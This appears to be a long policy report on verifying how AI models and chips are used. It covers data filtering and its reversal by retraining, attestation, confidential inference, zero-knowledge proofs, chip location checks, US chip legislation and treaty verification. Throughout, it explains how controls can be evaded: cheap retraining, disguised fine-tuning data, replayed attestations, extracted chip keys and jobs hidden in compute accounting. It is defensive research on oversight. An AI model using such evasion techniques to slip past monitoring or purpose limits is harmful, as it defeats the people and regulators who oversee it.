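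In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins, then measured how much retraining it took to match the performance of an unfiltered model. For the largest model, it took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. The smallest models recovered that performance before the first measurement. Using a similar calculation, they estimate that reversing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100.

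The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable training data. Protein sequences are mostly public, but for other subjects the data may be the main expense, so they suggest controlling access to the data or to the models. Controlling access to data would not hold back an insurer, which already owns years of claims records.

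An operator may be able to get around the limit without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions on the missing subject well when the prompt included the relevant text. Adding a second defence, which disrupts how the model processes the subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested withstood retraining and this kind of prompt together.

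Fine-tuning for a permitted task can also bring back part of what developers removed. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on permitted, non-viral protein measurements, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery when they trained their models on general Wikipedia text. The results may differ because the protein data was closely related to the missing subject.

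### A new task with no safeguard to break

Most of this research examines whether someone can make a model produce harmful answers, which a change of purpose usually doesn't involve. If the insurer fine-tunes the triage model on past claims to predict costs, there is no refusal behavior to overcome, because a model that only returns a number has none. Adapting an existing model to a new task is also ordinary engineering, generally lawful, and the main reason many people download models.

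*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily fine-tuning can adapt a model to a new task. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the paper's standard model, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, from 51% to 83% at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Tossing a coin would do about as well as the model did before fine-tuning. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, its accuracy rose from 51% to 79%.

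They then tried to make such adaptation harder. During pretraining, they updated only 70% of the weights, and they released the model without revealing which ones. Fine-tuning it in the usual way also changes the weights that were never trained, which makes learning less stable. With this protection, the model reached 76% on the first test and 64% on the second. The protection reduces the gain but doesn't prevent it, and an insurer might still profit from a somewhat worse cost predictor.

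In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a more ambitious goal, which they called non-fine-tunable learning. They worried that people would adapt ordinary image classifiers to guess sensitive traits such as sexual orientation. Their method simulates many attempts to fine-tune a model for a barred task and adjusts the weights so that such attempts make little progress. In tests on seven barred tasks and six model designs, fine-tuning took at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

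If that result holds up against determined attackers, it is the most any such method can achieve, because an operator can always train a new model from scratch. Having to do so would be a formidable barrier for a large language model, but it may be no barrier for a small triage model, since an insurer with its own data could train a cost predictor in an afternoon.

The method also requires the provider to name each task it wants to block and collect examples of it, which doesn't suit a declared purpose that permits only one task. For example, the provider could block the model from predicting insurance costs, but an employer could still use it to predict sick leave.

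### What a verifier can check

A regulator can compare hashes to check that the hospital still has the approved triage file, but a mismatch may have a harmless cause. Compressing the weights to run on a cheaper chip changes the hash just as fine-tuning does, so each legitimate new version needs its own approval.

The hash can also match when the hospital is running a different model, because some forms of fine-tuning leave the original weights alone and store the changes in an adapter, a small extra file that the software loads alongside them. The regulator has to check everything the software loads, including adapters, filters and instructions. It also needs evidence that the machine used these files, which attestation may supply.

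Testing the model's behaviour can complement the hash. An inspector could give the model a set of insurance cases and measure how well it predicts costs. To find out whether an ability is missing or hidden, the inspector could briefly retrain a copy and test it again, as Roland and colleagues did. If the copy still does poorly, that suggests an operator with a similar retraining budget couldn't bring out the ability either, but one with a larger budget might.

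Providers have better control if they keep the weights and offer fine-tuning as a service. The hospital uploads its training data, the provider trains the model, and the hospital can use the result but doesn't receive the weights. The provider can inspect the data, test each new version and refuse to run it. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control, and that providers can't enforce them on released weights.

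Such a service makes purpose easier to check than monitoring individual requests does. A nurse and an underwriter may submit the same medical history, but training a cost predictor requires thousands of histories labeled with their costs. The provider could easily tell dollar amounts from urgency scores. The insurer could convert the amounts to a scale from 1 to 10, and Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can disguise harmful training data to get past a provider's checks. The provider could still compare a sample of the scores with those a triage nurse would have given.

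Neither hashes nor a controlled service helps once somebody has an unencrypted copy of the weights. The regulator can compare hashes only for files it knows about, so it could find the approved file at the hospital every week and never learn that the insurer had a copy too. The insurer doesn't need the provider's service if it can fine-tune that copy on its own computer. After a public release, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the existing copies (International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues).

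## What does cryptographic attestation prove about use?

A hospital could show an inspector the approved triage model and run a different one. Attestation addresses this by having the processor report what it loaded, in a form the hospital can't alter.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the hospital runs the triage model on a server with a secure enclave. Newer enclaves are often confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, and in a confidential one the processor encrypts the memory so that the server's owner can't read it. A regulator could check the server as follows:

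1. The provider publishes the hashes of the approved program and weights.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected register: new value = H(old value ‖ H(next piece)). H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order.
3. The program loads the weights, hashes them too, and passes the result to the processor.
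4. The regulator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights, the nonce and its own firmware version. The signing key never leaves the chip.
6. The regulator checks the signature and then the certificate chain, a series of signatures through which the chip's maker vouches for the key.
7. The regulator checks that the nonce is its own, that the firmware has no known flaws, and that the hashes match the published ones.

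The nonce is needed because the report passes through ordinary software that the hospital controls. Without the nonce, the hospital could save a valid report on Monday, load another model on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. If the model runs on a separate AI chip, the regulator needs a report from that chip as well.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. An enclave program for AI is usually a general loader that can run many models, so its measurement is the same whether it loads the triage model or a cost predictor. The program can also hash the weights, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) warns that hashing them too early in the loading process, or leaving their order unspecified, could give two very different models the same hash.

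If every check succeeds, the regulator knows that a genuine chip had loaded this program and these weights when it answered. It doesn't know who sent the requests, why, or what they did with the scores. If the insurer rented its own server and ran the approved program there, it would get an equally valid report. The regulator also doesn't know what else ran. As Gloria Z points out, the owner of the hospital's server could start a second virtual machine with a different model, and neither machine could detect the other. To rule that out, the regulator would need an account of all the computing in the building.

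### Putting the rule inside the program

Attestation becomes evidence about use when the program it identifies blocks other uses. *SGX Enforcement of Use-Based Privacy* (Birrell, Gjerdrum and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, built on SGX, Intel's enclave technology at the time. Each piece of personal data carries a policy that permits a use according to who is asking, for what purpose and with which program. Before releasing the data, the data store can require an attestation and check the program's hash against a list of approved programs.

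This approach has been tried on PMSys, an application in which elite footballers in Scandinavia record their mood, sleep, fitness and injuries, and coaches see averages. The data store releases the raw entries only to an enclave that has proved it runs the averaging program. The coach's software receives the average, which anyone with permission may then use. Knowing what the program does is nearly enough to know what the players' data is used for, because a squad's average reveals little about how one player slept. That would not be true of a triage score, which is as useful to an insurance underwriter as to a nurse.

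The attestation also covers only the program. Birrell and colleagues use an ordinary login token to identify the person making the request, and they do not verify the purpose that person states.

The slowdown depended on where the checking took place. When the data store checked every request itself, computing an average took 35–62% longer. A checking program in an enclave at the recipient's end reduced this to as little as 3%. When developers wrote the checks into their own applications, the overhead was 0–14%, but the data store could no longer list every approved program in advance and had to trust the developers' labels. Birrell and colleagues consider this last design adequate only against companies that fear being caught.

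For the triage model, the provider could tie each score to a patient by writing a rule into the program. The program would score a medical history only if the request carried a digital signature from the emergency department's admission system, and it would stop after 300 patients a day. If the insurer then ran the approved program on a rented server, it would get no scores.

A dishonest hospital employee could still register the insurer's applicants as patients. But if 200 real patients arrive each day, only 100 places are left, so registering 40,000 applicants would take 400 days and leave 40,000 false admissions in the hospital's records. The employee could also copy real patients' scores and sell them, which no rule inside the program can prevent.

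### Releasing the weights only to the approved program

The rule is useless if the insurer can delete it, and anyone with the unencrypted weights can write a new program without it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a way to prevent this. The provider stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key on a separate key server. When an enclave starts, it creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key so that only that enclave can decrypt it, and sends it. If someone has removed the rule, the measurement is different and the key server does not send the key.

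Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic designed this to protect weights from theft and users' data from exposure, not to enforce purpose limits. But the same step can protect any rule the provider writes into the program. It can also block fine-tuning if the approved program has no training code and never passes the weights on. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls Anthropic's work a high-level design, so that work isn't evidence of how Anthropic runs Claude today.

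The key server is the obvious target. If it belongs to the provider's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the server's policy and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every release of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key server offline until someone needs it. The log would also be useful to a regulator because, if the weights never leave the provider unencrypted, it lists every enclave that has decrypted them, which is close to a list of all working copies.

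Everyone involved also has to agree that the program does what it should. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read its source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, which lets anyone turn the same source code into exactly the same program file. Without one, whoever builds the program could add a hidden function, and the regulator would be comparing hashes of a file whose contents it doesn't know.

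### Systems in use

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, introduced in 2024, uses attestation to back up a declared purpose. When an iPhone can't handle a request itself, it sends the data to Apple's servers. Apple promises to use the data only to answer that request and then delete it. The phone encrypts the data only for servers whose measurements appear in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Apple committed to publishing the software within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner, so that researchers can search it for code that keeps or diverts data. The servers have no remote login for staff, even in emergencies.

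This is good evidence about what Apple does with the data, but not about what the customer does with the answers. Apple also can't find out the way providers usually do, by reading the requests. If the hospital's provider adopted the same design to protect patients, it would also protect an insurer that used the hospital's account.

Gloria Z proposes putting the monitoring inside the enclave. The attested program would pass every request through a misuse classifier, record summary data in a log that nobody can change undetected, and send flagged requests to a second enclave for a decision. An auditor could confirm from the attestation that every request to that program goes through these checks, without reading any of the requests. On the Pentagon's classified network, this could give an outside inspector evidence that OpenAI's classifiers run on the traffic, but it wouldn't help the classifiers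 determine whether a phone number belongs to an American.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia chips, and that its full protections would be phased in over the summer. Nvidia says that nobody, including those who built the system, can see users' data. But Nvidia's newest servers link several AI chips through switches, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a customer's attestation doesn't yet cover the software that controls those switches. Cohere's *Security Model* says customers of its confidential service don't need to trust Cohere or the cloud company, but notes that some of the hardware vendor's firmware is closed-source.

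An enclave can also certify a test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that won't show its weights and an auditor that won't show its test questions, in case the provider trains the model to pass. Both encrypt their material and load it into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Later, each answer a user receives can come with an attestation that the model with that score produced it. An auditor could use this to test whether the triage model refuses insurance cases, and patients could then check that the hospital runs the model that passed.

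### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on an Amazon enclave that can't use AI chips. Producing 100,000 tokens with a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model cost $5.80 in the enclave and $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one. The uncompressed model cost $0.12 on an AI chip. Doing without the AI chip therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. Newer Nvidia chips support enclaves themselves, which largely removes the extra cost of doing without an AI chip.

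| Test | Setting | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200 chips | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | Nvidia B300, standard software | 13–27% |

Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business. They agree that the AI chip calculates about as fast as before, and that the delay arises when it exchanges instructions and data with the main processor, because the two must encrypt everything they send each other. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A simulated step of text generation needed about 181 instructions. It took 2.4 times as long when they were sent one by one, but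 only 4% longer when the software bundled them. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost performance in one test by changing a single setting. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong reason for an operator to refuse attestation, at least on recent chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights turn the given input into that answer. The verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing more about the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer's computation separately, so many machines can share the work. The verifier also checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model.

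The difficulty is how much computing the provider must do. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself, because every elementary step needs its own cryptographic operations. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds for each pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove.

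That may be too pessimistic, since a model can process a finished text in a single pass. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a developer trained a model, reports 131 seconds for a pass over 512 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters, and 16 seconds for one with 125 million. These times cover only the operations included in the paper's proof.

Sixteen seconds would be tolerable for a small triage model that returns one score per patient. At that rate, a hospital with 200 patients a day could prove every score with less than an hour of computing. The regulator would then know, without trusting Intel or Nvidia, that the approved weights had produced each score the hospital submitted, but it would know nothing about scores the hospital didn't submit.

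Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. A neural network computes each internal value from earlier ones: a_j = φ(Σ w_ij × a_i), where each w_ij is a weight and φ is a fixed function. The provider commits to all the internal values from one run. The verifier picks an output at random and recomputes it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those values and repeats the check, continuing until it reaches the input. If the provider used a substantially different model, at least one of these checks should fail.

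The check follows a whole path because spot checks of single values often missed the difference, which tended to appear only in the late layers. The provider's work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the check reveals some of the weights and internal values, and it relies on experiments in which the cheating strategies tested failed, so a cleverer one might still succeed.

### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

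A verifier with its own copy of the model can run it again on some of the recorded inputs and compare the results. This would expose a hospital that had secretly fine-tuned the triage model, because the scores would no longer match.

Language models are harder to check because they choose words partly at random, and because small rounding differences between machines can change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues mention a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with the randomness switched off.

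The method makes a language model's random choice of tokens repeatable. The model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. The software adds random noise g, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total, ℓ + T × g. If provider and verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, they agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the verifier measures how far the provider's token's total falls below that of its own choice. Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly.

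The check adds no work for the provider. It also takes the verifier little work, because a model can often process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it wrote it. Rechecking 1% of all answers would therefore need about 0.2–0.3% of the computing used to produce all of them. *EigenAI* (2026) takes a stricter approach, controlling the hardware and software so closely that repeated runs match bit for bit. Any difference is then evidence of a fault or of cheating, but the provider and verifier must use the same type of chip.

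Checks like these are worth making even when nobody suspects misuse. Karvonen and colleagues report that when the developer of the Kimi K2 model compared companies offering it to customers, some companies' versions matched the original's use of software tools only 61–72% of the time.

Recomputation, like a zero-knowledge proof, cannot show whether a system is used only for its declared purpose. An insurer that runs the approved model unchanged will pass every time, whatever it uses the outputs for, and the sample never includes unrecorded runs. The verifier also has to see the inputs, such as a hospital's medical records, unless it rechecks the runs inside an enclave.

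### What attestation takes on trust

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip's maker above all. Anyone who controls the maker's certification keys could produce a valid report for any software, even without a chip. A hospital regulator can probably accept that risk, but a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty may not trust a company based in the rival's country. Gloria Z regards this as one of the hardest problems to solve.

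Using several makers reduces the need to trust any one of them. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestations that depend on at least two independent companies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. They acknowledge that this makes secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the model.

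Physical access is a more immediate worry, because the operator being checked often owns the building. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's enclaves with fairly cheap equipment. Both companies replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution, seals each server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. It also hides which user sent a request, so an intruder who had broken into one server couldn't direct a particular person's data to it. These measures protect users from intruders in Apple's data centres. An insurer that runs a server in its own basement has no outside observer and could attack the server itself.

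Attestation measurements can also leave out settings that change how the software behaves. Gloria Z cites an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that this happened often in WhatsApp's enclave system. If the triage program's admission rule depended on such a setting, the hospital could switch the rule off without changing the hash.

Machine-checked proofs, which show that a program meets a written specification, may make such errors rarer. A proof could show that the triage program never returns a score without a signed admission, but people would still have to decide whether a signed admission is good enough evidence of an emergency.

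Finally, every attestation depends on its digital signatures being impossible to forge. If someone could forge them, a server could pass all of the regulator's checks while running any software.

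## Can chips and data centres enforce or report what they are used for?

An attestation describes one program on one machine. To rule out a second, secret use, the hospital's regulator would need an account of all the other computing in the building. Some researchers hope the chips can provide it. Large AI models run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which only a few companies make. A government can count and track these chips, which it can't do with copies of a file. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or around an AI chip that limits or reports the chip's use.

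Most of this work concerns export controls and possible treaties, so the declared purposes are broad. A buyer might promise that its chips will stay in Malaysia, or a government might promise that a data centre serves only civilians. A chip can't detect either purpose, but it can report roughly where it is, how much it computes, which chips it exchanges data with and, with more difficulty, which program it runs.

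### Checking where a chip is

The most developed mechanism is a location check based on response time:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and replies at once.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds, one for each direction, therefore puts the chip within 200 km.

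Using several landmarks together narrows down the chip's location. An operator can delay the chip's reply to make it seem farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster to make it seem nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. The operator's best attack is to extract the chip's key and have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider protecting this key the main security problem.

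Data on real networks takes detours and runs into delays, which makes the location estimate less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell a hospital from an insurer across town.

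Developers have already demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Nvidia introduced its own location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It combines response times with readings from the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, probably a small share of those in use. Nvidia also continues to check customers' sites after delivery.

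A chip can stay where its buyer promised and still be used by someone else. For example, a GPU in Malaysia passes every location check even when a company in Beijing is renting time on it. The US government has addressed this with a law, not with technology. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that use advanced American chips have needed a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent company's headquarters, are in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as an "end-use control", although the rule depends on who the customer is and not on what the customer computes. The data centre has to find out who owns its customers, and a shell company might deceive it.

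### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of position

Congress may soon direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would do this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

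On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one the sponsors needed. The act is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

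The strength of the evidence the act would provide depends on how a company complies. The draft allows facility inspections, company declarations, or signals sent by the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A declaration rests only on the company's word, and all three options concern where the chip is. An earlier Senate text would also have had the Commerce Department study "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip computes, within a year. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the department could then have required such checks within another two years.

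Nvidia used to oppose measures of this kind. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. It announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement about two weeks later, on the eve of three days of congressional hearings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

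Whatever its motives, Nvidia can't credibly call location checks impossible while it requires its customers to use them. The announcement therefore settles part of the argument about feasibility, but it doesn't show that the checks would withstand operators who want to defeat them, as smugglers do.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering questions requires them to exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. Connections within each group would be fast, but the group's connection to the outside, though able to carry text, would be too slow for training.

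Training a model across several groups of chips requires far more outside bandwidth than serving one. Suppose a group serves a model with 70 billion parameters and produces 100,000 tokens a second. At 200 bytes per token, including packaging, it needs an outside connection of 20 megabytes a second. If the same group joins a training run with other groups, it has to share a correction for every parameter after each step. At two bytes per parameter, that is 140 gigabytes, which would take almost two hours to send over the same connection, so a run of 100,000 steps would take 22 years.

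Engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication, by compressing the corrections or sharing them less often, so a limit that works today may be too generous in a few years. The idea is still only a proposal, but Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the more promising ones because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. It would need inspectors in the building, since a technician could otherwise plug in another cable.

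A bandwidth limit could support a promise that a data centre only runs finished models, but not a promise about what those models are used for.

### Expiring licences and signed receipts

A chip could also be designed to require a licence before starting a large job. A licensing authority would sign each licence, which would name the chip, the permitted amount of computing and an end date. The chip would check the signature using the authority's public key, which it would store, and check the date using a clock that the operator can't set back. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring licences only for certain computations, such as those above a size threshold, so most users would never notice them.

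An authority that learns of misuse could punish the operator by declining to renew the chip's licence. But it must learn of the misuse from another source, because the licence contains no evidence of what the chip did.

Signed receipts would provide some evidence of what chips are used for. For each job, the chip or a processor next to it would record hashes of the program, the model and the data, count the operations and sign the result. Software could then add up receipts from thousands of chips to prove a general claim, for example that nobody used more than a certain amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the exact amount.

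Chips can only partly report what they are used for. Nvidia already sells chips that can attest to the software running on them, but there is no reliable way yet to produce a record of a whole workload. A dishonest operator could write a program that looks like an approved one but does something else, and researchers have not yet worked out how a verifier would recognise it.

### A guarantee processor beside every chip

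Petrie and colleagues propose combining these functions in one device, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned their three papers. The AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a general-purpose "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so the processor could check a job, encrypt its results, sign claims about it or stop it.

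If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys, including the one that signs claims. It could also blow microscopic fuses and ruin the chip. The guarantee processor would block the chip unless it installed an update regularly, perhaps every three months, so that the chip could not keep running with old security flaws or old rules. The chip's owner could set the rules alone or, for a treaty, a group of states could set them by agreement.

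The proposal comes closest to checking purpose with what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A model trained on FlexHEG chips would leave them only in encrypted form, and only approved devices could decrypt it. A state could then show that its civilian AI runs only in known civilian data centres and not in secret military systems. That would be valuable assurance that the model isn't running on board a drone, but the guarantee processor couldn't tell whether a person typing a question into the civilian system was a soldier. Petrie and colleagues also discuss putting FlexHEG chips inside weapons to prove which limits the weapons' software contains, but they acknowledge that it would be very difficult to prevent an army from swapping out the chip during a conflict.

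They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. The papers describe a design, not a working device. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one variant in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

### What shows up in the accounts

Checking a whole data centre partly involves compute accounting. The operator declares every job, the verifier estimates how much the chips could have computed in total, and the two compare the figures. If the declared jobs use nearly all the capacity, too little is left for a forbidden job.

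A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, can perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter to produce a token and six per parameter to train on one. The following table applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters and assumes that the chips run at full speed, which real chips never quite reach.

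| Job | Operations | Share of the month's capacity | Time on the whole data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 24% | 7.3 days |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.0005% | 13 seconds |
| A million answers of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.0005% | 14 seconds |
| 40,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, one per insurance applicant | 5.6 × 10^18 | 0.00002% | 0.6 seconds |

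If the verifier can estimate the total to within 5%, the uncertainty is 1.3 × 10^24 operations. A secret training run is almost five times as large and would leave an obvious gap, unless the operator spread it over five months or several data centres. But the same uncertainty could hide nine billion answers. To notice the insurer's 40,000 answers, the verifier would need to know the total to within one part in five million.

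Fine-tuning is just as easy to miss in records of computing use. An operator could retrain a translation model to summarise intercepted messages, and this would take less computing time than the data centre loses to a brief cooling fault.

A verifier can also try to classify a chip's workload from its power use, memory use or network traffic. Training tends to make many chips work and pause together, while the workload from answering customers rises and falls with demand during the day. Scher and Thiergart think such classification would be difficult against a state that disguises its jobs, though temporary access to the operator's code would help. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only separate training from answering customers, and could not distinguish one use, such as triage, from another, such as underwriting.

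### Six layers of evidence

The most detailed plan for checking a rival state comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who reviewed earlier proposals and interviewed 18 experts. They consider only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- the declared jobs produced the declared models and outputs;
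- those models, data and programs have the required properties, for example a low score on a test of dangerous abilities;
- the declared jobs account for all the computing in known data centres;
- nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each is meant to reveal a violation on its own, so an operator would have to evade all six to hide a violation.

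| Layer | What it would provide | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records of what the chip ran | Some versions are common; full verification is unsolved | The verifier may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange, to compare with declared jobs | Proposed; some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
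| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, to estimate total computing | Proposed; could fit existing chips | Needs a trusted computer centre to rerun declared jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon | People may lie well |
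| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The layers that need no new technology are the most useful for checking purpose. An engineer may know that a "civilian" data centre works for the army, which no power meter can reveal. Similarly, Microsoft learned what its storage bills meant only after people had talked to the Guardian. The US Senate took a step in this direction in May 2026, when it unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. But a programme like this works better against a company than against a state that can threaten its own engineers.

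Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are also cautious about the technology, and suggest that giving inspectors access can often replace it. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now if governments let them in.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

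A more recent design concentrates on the data centre's connection to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would place a "Secure Gateway Device" on every cable that carries information in or out. It would work as follows:

1. The device rewrites the parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, such as certain numbers in its header, and evens out the timing. The replacement numbers come from a procedure in which the operator and the verifier both contribute randomness, so neither can choose them.
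2. It computes a hash of the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
3. A simple optical splitter on that line gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing but hashes leaves the building.
4. The operator stores the contents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to deliver the matching contents to a secure facility, which reruns the declared job and compares the results without showing them to the verifier.

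An operator could still run an undeclared job, but its results would have to stay inside the building or leave as traffic that does not match any declared job. Unlike most proposals, the method does not require either side to trust a processor that the other side made.

Storage would be a considerable but manageable burden. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token is sent in its own message with about 200 bytes of overhead. A million answers of 1,000 tokens would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If all 10,000 chips in the earlier example answered questions nonstop at full speed, they would produce about 37,000 terabytes a month, roughly three times what the Israeli military reportedly kept on Microsoft's Dutch servers.

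The number of spot checks a verifier needs depends on the fraction of records the operator misreports, not on total traffic. With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. If the operator misreports one in a million, 3,200 checks give the verifier only a 0.3% chance, and a 96% chance would require 3.2 million checks.

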